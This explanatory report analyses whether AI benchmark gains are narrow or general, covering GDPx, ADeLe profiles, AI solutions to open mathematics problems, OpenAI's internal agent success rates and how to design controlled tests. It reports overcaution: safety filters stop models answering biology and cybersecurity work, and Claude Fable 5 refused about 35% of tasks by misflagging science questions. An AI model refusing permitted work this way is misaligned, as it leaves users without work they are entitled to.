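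*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark of professional work in eleven fields, from chip design to law. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks. Yet Gemini 4 Argon scores 65.4% on a finance test run by another company, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. The zeros show that the GDPx finance tasks are very hard, but they can't show which models have narrow abilities, because nearly all the models get the same score.

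The order of the models changes between single reasoning tests and broader collections. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with perfect scores, on Vals AI's test of informatics olympiad problems. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Astra is about 13 points ahead. But Argon led the Vals Index, Vals AI's broader score based on work that has economic value, with 68.9% on 6 October 2026. Astra had 63.1% and was also behind three Anthropic models. A reader could not have predicted the gap of almost six points on the Vals Index from the olympiad tie, and the ARC-AGI-3 result would have suggested the opposite order.

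Astra is still a broadly capable model. It beats the best models from 14 other companies on the Vals Index, which a system built for puzzle games could not do. The rankings suggest that a top score on a reasoning test is good evidence that a major developer's model is among the leaders, but doesn't reliably show which of the leaders is best at something else.

The leading model also varies by field within GDPx. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best overall score and comes first in hardware design, chip design and quantitative trading. Astra leads in materials science and in research on improving AI itself, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology and narrowly in software engineering. Kan and colleagues also found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses, much as Epoch AI found with Claude.

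Some of these differences have causes other than ability. Opus 5.5 and Astra lose marks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment because safety filters sometimes stop them from answering. Kan and colleagues think Gemini's lead in biology probably comes from weaker filters. Small differences in rank may also be noise. On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf*, a test of working with professional documents, at least seven models share first place with scores from 30.6% to 35%, presumably because the test can't reliably separate them.

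### Profiles of demands and abilities

The index and the principal components both depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative, points out that an ability shared by all current models, or lacking in all of them, does not appear as a factor because it causes no differences between them. One earlier analysis of language models found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to the limited range of tests.

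*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, presents a method that begins by describing the questions in benchmarks. The researchers defined 18 scales. Most measure demands on abilities, such as logical reasoning, or on knowledge of a subject, but one measures how unusual a question is, to allow for models having seen similar ones in training, and another measures how long the task is. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. Each level is meant to be about ten times as demanding as the one below, so that roughly one person in ten can answer a question at level 2 and one in a thousand can answer one at level 4. The researchers did not calibrate this rule of thumb on real people. They checked a sample of GPT-4o's ratings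 against the consensus of five of the researchers, and the agreement was good.

Next, the team ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. This number comes from one model's results, so unlike an ECI, it does not change when somebody releases another model.

A good test of logical reasoning should include both easy and hard reasoning questions and require little else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions for the abilities it was supposed to measure. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation but depended largely on finding the relevant details in a long text.

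Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model, using the model's past successes and failures, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured the classifier's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

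| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the classifier's training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question text reached 0.79 on the omitted tasks and fell further behind on whole omitted benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* misleadingly reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure almost certainly comes from the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is not a percentage of correct predictions and applies to familiar tasks. The AUROC for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks was 0.851.

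### Whether the profiles settle the dispute about reasoning

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason, often from tests all labelled "reasoning". Zhou and colleagues use a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, to explain the conflict. The model scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its quantitative reasoning ability is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while the hard olympiad problems are mostly at level 4, with some at level 5.

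The method also explains why the same model scores slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy half of OlymMATH (61.8%), although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA requires much more scientific knowledge. In their supplementary material, Zhou and colleagues argue that the GPQA scores developers cite as proof of reasoning are mostly proof of expert knowledge.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a study showing that many of the conflicting claims about AI reasoning were about different levels of difficulty. The announcement says the study resolves the debate, and that AI can reason "but only to a point", but a single level of ability doesn't seem to explain all the results. A model with an ability of 4.5 should have a better than even chance at level 4, yet this one solved only 13.3% of the hard olympiad problems,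 probably because they make several high demands at once. If a model has a 55% chance of meeting each of three demands, and they are independent, it will meet all three only 17% of the time. Predicting a score therefore requires the full set of demands, not just a single level for "reasoning".

The profiles are also out of date, since the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The collection had few questions at level 5 or above, so it would need harder ones to measure the limits of models that now write perfect olympiad proofs.

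A more basic problem is that narrow training can distort a profile. If most of the hard quantitative questions in the collection came from olympiads, a model drilled on olympiad problems would get a high rating for quantitative reasoning in general. That rating would predict success on equally demanding problems in engineering or finance, where the model might fail. This may partly explain the weaker predictions for omitted benchmarks, although Zhou and colleagues attribute them to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. Including hard questions from many fields would make the mistake less likely, unless the developer had also trained the model on all of those fields.

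## Performance on open problems and everyday work

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark because its questions, or similar ones, already exist. Open problems in mathematics and a software company's daily work were not designed to test AI, so success at them is harder to attribute to preparation. It is also harder to measure, because developers choose which tasks to try and rarely publish the model's failures.

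### Three open problems

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but some problems that seem unsolved already have published solutions. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, showed within days that GPT-5 had instead found solutions other people had published. Finding them is useful in a literature search but is little evidence of reasoning ability.

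Seven months later OpenAI announced a real solution. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI language model disproved this. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing mathematical tools but apparently applied them where nobody had before. Mathematicians cleaned up its proof, and Bloom signed the accompanying paper. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks experts had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture, which would mean the model succeeded partly by exploring possibilities they had not.

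In September 2026 OpenAI announced a much bigger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for determining whether smooth flows in three dimensions stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found a singularity. The agents worked for 88 hours, according to The Next Web. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

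Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

The human contribution is less clear. Two outside mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were working on related problems and published their own results with Lean versions. Axios describes questions about outsiders' unpublished research, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its project began. The dispute matters for more than credit because knowing which approach is likely to work can be a very large hint, and Lean can confirm a proof without showing who thought of the approach.

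The third result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each one. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position, and the task is to find out whether any setting satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew exponentially, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, it always would.

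On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. In *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, Popular AI (2026) attributes OpenAI's algorithm to "an internal AI system". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

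OpenAI's proof needed human input to become intelligible. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, the company asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release it. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication.

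OpenAI had also checked the result in Lean. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, and people still have to check that the statement means what the announcement claims. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, though for a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. He also calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. Neither algorithm will help with practical work such as chip design, but that hardly weakens the results as evidence about reasoning, because the hypothesis was about how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger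 without limit.

An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lean version of the generalised hypothesis by Alpöge.

Outsiders can't tell from the label "internal" whether a model is general-purpose, and a developer could have trained one mostly on research mathematics. Still, a model trained only for olympiad problems would be very unlikely to produce any of these 2026 results. Contest problems have known solutions that a strong student can find in an hour or two, whereas specialists had failed for decades to solve these problems.

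### Missing failures and automatic checks

The number of open problems a model has solved does not show how often it succeeds unless the developer also reports how many it attempted. One developer's model might solve 10 of 12 problems and another's 10 of 1,000, and both developers could announce 10 solved problems. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation when it published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists, describing them as "curated illustrations" that were not a systematic sample and did not cover every way the model fails.

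The solved problems may also have been easier than they seemed. Scientific American describes a proof in which the AI combined methods people had already tried and got slightly further with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, points out that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. OpenAI released the prompt for this proof, and the prompt includes some of the odd tricks engineers use to steer a model. Those tricks are also a human contribution, though a fairly general one if they work on other problems.

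In mathematics, a correct answer can also be recognised reliably, which is not true of most work. Suppose an agent finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. Ten thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 99.995%), and an automatic checker could pick it out. If the agent instead wrote business plans and one in 1,000 was good, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten good plans and 9,990 bad ones, and someone would have to find the good ones.

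In the Navier–Stokes case, the 17 hours of formal checking in Lean came after the agents had a proof, so they must have judged many partial arguments by other means. But a step in a proof is usually easier to judge than a step in a business plan. A mistake in a proof also has a good chance of being found, while a similar mistake in a market forecast or a legal strategy might go unnoticed for years. On 6 October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

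### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks its researchers give them. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
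| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to October |

These are jobs that somebody wanted done, so the rise is better evidence of useful ability than another benchmark score would be. But the comparison isn't controlled, because researchers decide what to delegate and may have learned which jobs suit an agent. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. The figures could instead understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents vaguer and harder work.

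According to OpenAI's earlier report under the same title, from September, the company was using an AI classifier at the time to judge whether tasks succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Leaving out uncertain outcomes is sensible, but the success rates then cover work with a recognisable result and would seldom reflect a poor choice of research direction.

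Some of the most persuasive evidence in the September report is informal. During 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless the agents were solving a good share of their problems, which nobody had designed to make a model look good.

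Agents seem to do less well at deciding what to work on. In the September report, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap in judgment between agents and people may be closing.

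### From code to released software

On a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a change to the code only has to pass the tests. A software team also needs it to fit the design of the program and has to be willing to maintain it. OpenAI's use of Codex on its own systems gives some idea of the difference. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) gives the figures for just over three months of work on changes that had made ChatGPT slower:

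| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | More than 1,700 |
| Cause found | More than 600 |
| Fix proposed | 400 |
| Shipped fixes that agents influenced or matched | 50 |
| Shipped fixes exactly as Codex wrote them | 15 |

Codex found a cause in over a third of its investigations of slowdowns at OpenAI, but fewer than 4% of its proposed fixes shipped unchanged. Top systems pass 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but every one of those tasks has a known fix, whereas some of the slowdowns may have had no worthwhile fix. Engineers may also have rejected correct code because they preferred another solution, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how often Codex was right. It does show that getting from a plausible change to one a team will accept can take a lot of judgment, which a benchmark that only runs tests doesn't measure.

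Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

The same numbers could appear even if all the extra code was good. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%. The other 64% (choosing features, reviewing, testing, talking to customers) takes as long as before. The total work falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, so the team can make 100/77 times as many releases, which is about 30% more. The real share of coding may be quite different. Downloads also depend on demand, since users don't install twice as many apps just because developers have written twice as many.

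OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research. As agents take over the parts that are easiest to automate, the rest takes up more of the researchers' time and becomes the bottleneck. A small rise in output is therefore weak evidence against a model's general ability, and a large rise in lines of code is weak evidence for it.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

A person with general ability can normally do easy things too. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026) calls models "jagged" when they reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Kelly and colleagues, who like the first group are mostly at Google DeepMind, published Humanity's First Exam in November to measure how reliable models are on elementary questions.

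Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, some with images. In one, the AI must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

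Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate for one answer. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can succeed at least once, and family pass⁴ measures whether it succeeds every time, across repeated runs and related questions. The top five models had the following scores:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 96% to 98% |
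| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass⁴ | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass⁴ score, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the gap for the top models follows from simple arithmetic. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. The family score therefore shows what a 3% error rate means to someone who needs the right answer every time, such as a company that wants to run a process without supervision, but it doesn't reveal a hidden failure that pass@1 missed.

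The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions. To enter the exam, an original question had to make at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 fail at least once in four tries. It also had to have "shock value", meaning failure would look absurd in such a capable system. Models will presumably do better on the easy questions people ask every day. This selection does not explain why the newest models still fail, but it does mean that the exam's error rate does not measure how often models fail in everyday use.

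Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a neon sign may still reason well from what it wrongly saw. The exam is therefore weaker evidence against general reasoning ability than against the assumption that a model that can prove theorems can do anything easier. That assumption works fairly well for people, because someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always count mugs.

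### Whether success depends on checkable answers

On an optimistic reading, these results already show transfer across hard fields. Models have gone from contest problems to research problems in geometry, fluid dynamics and the theory of computation, and they also troubleshoot experiments and diagnose slow software. A developer could have prepared a model for any one of these tasks, but preparing it separately for each job a researcher might think of would be much harder. The rise in success on OpenAI's longer tasks and the empty office hours support this reading.

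Gary Marcus suspects instead that progress is strongest where answers can be checked. There is good reason to expect this, since reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and after training a developer can run thousands of attempts and use a checker to find one that works. The open problems all have checkable answers, while the complaints about slop and research judgment concern work that doesn't.

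METR's assessment of Anthropic also loosely fits Marcus's suspicion. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI, which reports the finding, notes that these gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

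Checkability can't be the whole explanation. Anyone can check how many mugs have no steam, yet models still get such questions wrong. Engineers can also test whether code for running models works and how fast it is, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving such code. They did far better at monitoring training runs, where they have to recognise problems that may not be precisely defined. A checkable answer probably makes a skill easier to train, but the developer still needs suitable examples and a reason to spend money on them.

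The evidence also favours Marcus's reading more than it should. Lean can check a proof, and a failed training run is hard to miss, but there is no comparable record of whether an agent gave good strategic advice. If models had improved just as much at giving advice, the improvement would be hard to demonstrate and would rarely make headlines. The case for transfer within mathematics and software is therefore strong, but there is little good evidence either way for work without clear answers. OpenAI's interviews are an exception, and they count modestly against transfer, because experienced researchers who use the agents every day still find the agents' judgment poor.

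## How to design a test that separates narrow from general gains

It is hard to prepare a model for everyday work, but results from everyday work are also uncontrolled. A planned test can keep the controls of a benchmark while using tasks that nobody could have prepared for. It would have six steps:

1. The developer fixes the model before anyone writes the tasks.
2. The developer declares the training data, prompts, harness, computation and number of attempts.
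3. The developer runs ablations, repeating the test without the suspected task-specific engineering.
4. An outside group adds tests in other fields and names those fields only after the developer has fixed the model.
5. Outsiders run the tests and grade the answers.
6. They give the previous model the same tasks under the same conditions.

### Fixing and declaring the system

A developer who can still change a model after seeing the tasks can fit the model to them. To guard against this, the developer could give an outsider a digital fingerprint of the model before seeing the tasks. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them.

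Testing under one product name doesn't guarantee that one model did all the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents. The model refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, and only a separate log showed the switch. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it had answered alone and on tasks that included Opus 4.8's work. Neither comparison is quite a test of Fable 5, because the first leaves out the flagged tasks, which may be easier or harder than the rest, and the second measures two models.

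The developer should declare the set-up before seeing the results, because trying ten prompts and reporting only the best result gives the model ten attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet has suggested a usable rule for harnesses. He rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer, as long as the developer reports the settings and the cost.

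A similar rule for training data would be harder to apply because developers cannot list every web page their model was trained on. But they can state how many examples of the test's task type they added, and whether anyone made them after seeing the benchmark.

### A two-by-two ablation

Suppose a system scores 80% on olympiad-style problems, with hints in its prompt and a curated corpus of worked solutions in its training data. To measure how much the hints and the corpus each contributed, the developer trains a second copy without the corpus and tests both copies with and without the hints. Outsiders also test all four set-ups on fields they choose at the time of testing.

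| Corpus | Hints | Olympiad-style problems | Newly named fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 56% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 62% | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 47% |

On the olympiad problems, the hints add 6 points without the corpus and 18 points with it. The corpus adds 12 points without the hints and 24 with them. Each ingredient therefore adds 12 more points when the other is present (18 − 6 or 24 − 12), and this difference is called the interaction. It might arise, for example, because the hints name methods that the model learned from the corpus.

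The total gain of 30 points consists of 6 from the hints alone, 12 from the corpus alone and 12 that appear only when both are present. Removing only the hints from the finished system would lower the score by 18 points, and removing only the corpus would lower it by 24. These losses add up to 42 points, more than the total gain, because they count the 12 points that require both ingredients twice.

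An interaction can also be negative. Suppose either ingredient alone raised the score from 50% to 70%, and both together raised it to 72%. Removing only one would cost 2 points, so the developer might conclude that neither mattered, although together they added 22. Removing both at once, as Ramasesh described for DeepMind's Olympiad system, avoids this mistake but can't show how much each contributed.

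The scores in the newly named fields show whether the gains are general. The hints add nothing there, so their benefit is narrow. The corpus adds 7 points, so some of what the model learned from it carries over. Dividing 7 by 12 would not give a meaningful rate of transfer, because a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on another. The Transferability Index has a similar weakness.

An ablation measures the effect of only what the developer removes. The 50% in the first row could still be due in large part to contest problems elsewhere in the training data. Two training runs on the same data can also produce models of slightly different strength, so the developer should ideally train several models with the corpus and several without it.

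### Fields named only afterwards

An outside group could write a long list of fields and, after the developer has finalized the model, test it on a few chosen at random. Preparing a model for every field on the list would be close to building a general-purpose model.

The choice of tests should follow from the claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* sets out two criteria from measurement theory. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and their correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If a developer claims that a model reasons better, the model should improve at finding faults in a contract and at planning an experiment, and improve less at recalling obscure facts. If recall improves just as much, the gain may be real but reflect knowledge more than reasoning.

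Most benchmarks fall far short of this standard. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling to choose tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 35.2% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. The review covers articles from six academic conferences, so it may miss benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Bean and colleagues' conclusion about GSM8K is a good example of a limited claim. They consider the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but say that anyone who extends the result to logical reasoning needs to explain the connection.

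Claude Opus 5's results on puzzle games show why a second test is useful. In July 2026 it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic had developed the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's results on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on data for this type of game.

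Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the weak result could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt is right that one game proves little, but different-sized gains on two tests don't prove much either, because the tests have different scales.

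A change in the models' order is harder to dismiss. Opus 5 tied with Fable 5 on Witness but was about ten points ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. Some fitting to ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems likely, alongside a smaller general improvement. Witness is also a test of puzzle games, so it can't show whether either gain carries over to work on contracts or experiments.

### Sampling error

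A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A system that scores 90% on 120 tasks has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/120), or about 2.7 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. If the 120 tasks were 30 groups of four near-copies, the standard error would be about 5.5 points.

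Six olympiad problems support only weak conclusions. A system that can solve half of all such problems will solve at least five out of six about 11% of the time, and one with a 61% success rate will solve all six about 5% of the time.

Running the same tasks repeatedly can't make up for having too few of them. Suppose that a model always solves 80% of the tasks that could appear on a test and solves the other 20% half the time, so its true success rate is 90%. On a test of 120 tasks, its score depends partly on luck in solving the uncertain tasks and partly on how many of them the test includes. Averaging ten runs removes most of the luck in solving them and lowers the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.9. But even a million runs would leave it at 1.8, because they would all use the same 120 tasks. Adding 120 new tasks and running all 240 once would also lower it to 1.9, with only 120 extra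 answers instead of the 1,080 needed for nine more runs.

The invented ablation would also need a large test. With 200 separate problems for each set-up, the 12-point interaction would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, because it combines the errors of four scores. The corpus's 7-point gain in the new fields would have a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could easily produce it.

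Giving every set-up the same tasks usually reduces the error in a comparison, since a hard task then counts against all of them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists which of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks the model solved at two effort settings. The results differed on only ten tasks, and maximum effort did better on most of them. This is only weak evidence for maximum effort, because even a split of eight to two or wider, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time if the two settings were equally good. The same method works for comparing a new model with its predecessor.

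### Who owns and sees the questions

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how a benchmark's funding can complicate an outside test. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know that OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

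In January 2025, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

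OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but outsiders could not check. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a held-out set.

For that set, Epoch AI reserved 50 problems whose statements OpenAI would receive without the solutions. This prevents OpenAI from training on Epoch AI's answers, but a company with the statements could still hire mathematicians to solve them or write imitations, and the other 250 problems would show it what kind of mathematics to expect. A score on only 50 problems is also imprecise. If a model's true success rate were 50% on both sets, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of almost eight points,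 so only a gap of about 15 points or more would be good evidence of memorised solutions.

### ARC Prize's policy and Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize gives developers less access to its questions. AI companies are among its donors, but under its testing policy they get no privileged access to hidden tasks and cannot delay results. Every provider must agree to zero data retention, which means not storing the tasks after the test. ARC Prize turns off web search and code tools by default and labels each ARC-AGI-3 score with the harness used. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public. An academic panel reviews the policy, but not each result.

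The leaderboard accepts commercial models only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push developers towards models that generalise. They probably do, but the rule is a weaker safeguard than it looks because a developer can sell a broadly useful model and still train it on puzzles.

ARC Prize also looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks, which works only if it knows which set is harder. Its current policy describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder. But ARC Prize's earlier *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says they were designed to be easier, and gives this as the reason Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private games. A higher score on the public games is a warning sign if the policy is right, but is expected if the earlier statement is right.

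When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that everything customers sent to the model be stored for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks under that rule and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic relaxed the requirement in September after business customers objected. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still gives 30 days as the normal rule for Fable models, including Fable 5.2, but allows exceptions that the company expressly authorises. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. Fable 5.2 is listed on all three benchmarks. ARC Prize requires zero retention from every provider, so Anthropic very probably granted it an exception.

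### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders who work inside a company could check declarations that others must take on trust. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI agrees the scope of their work and can redact confidential information or request delays.

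These arrangements could make it much easier to verify which prompts a developer used and how many attempts it discarded. But they may not cover training data, since employee-level access may not include everything the company holds, and the agreed scope may leave the data out. That would be a serious omission when separating narrow gains from general ones, because an evaluator who could search the training data for imitations of a benchmark could find preparation that an outside test would miss.

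### Secrecy, expense and age

Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to find mistakes in a test. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could examine the tasks, but outsiders can't examine a hidden set. Testers could publish the tasks once the models have answered them, but then they couldn't use them again.

Testing is also expensive. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but it reports that its twelve semi-private runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. Testing the previous model as well could double the bill. For the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid $115 for each 90-minute session, which comes to at least $57,500. The corpus ablation would probably be the most expensive step for a large model because it requires more training, though a developer could save money by repeating only the last stage. Time can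 also be short. Before Opus 5's release, ARC Prize had time to test it on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort setting.

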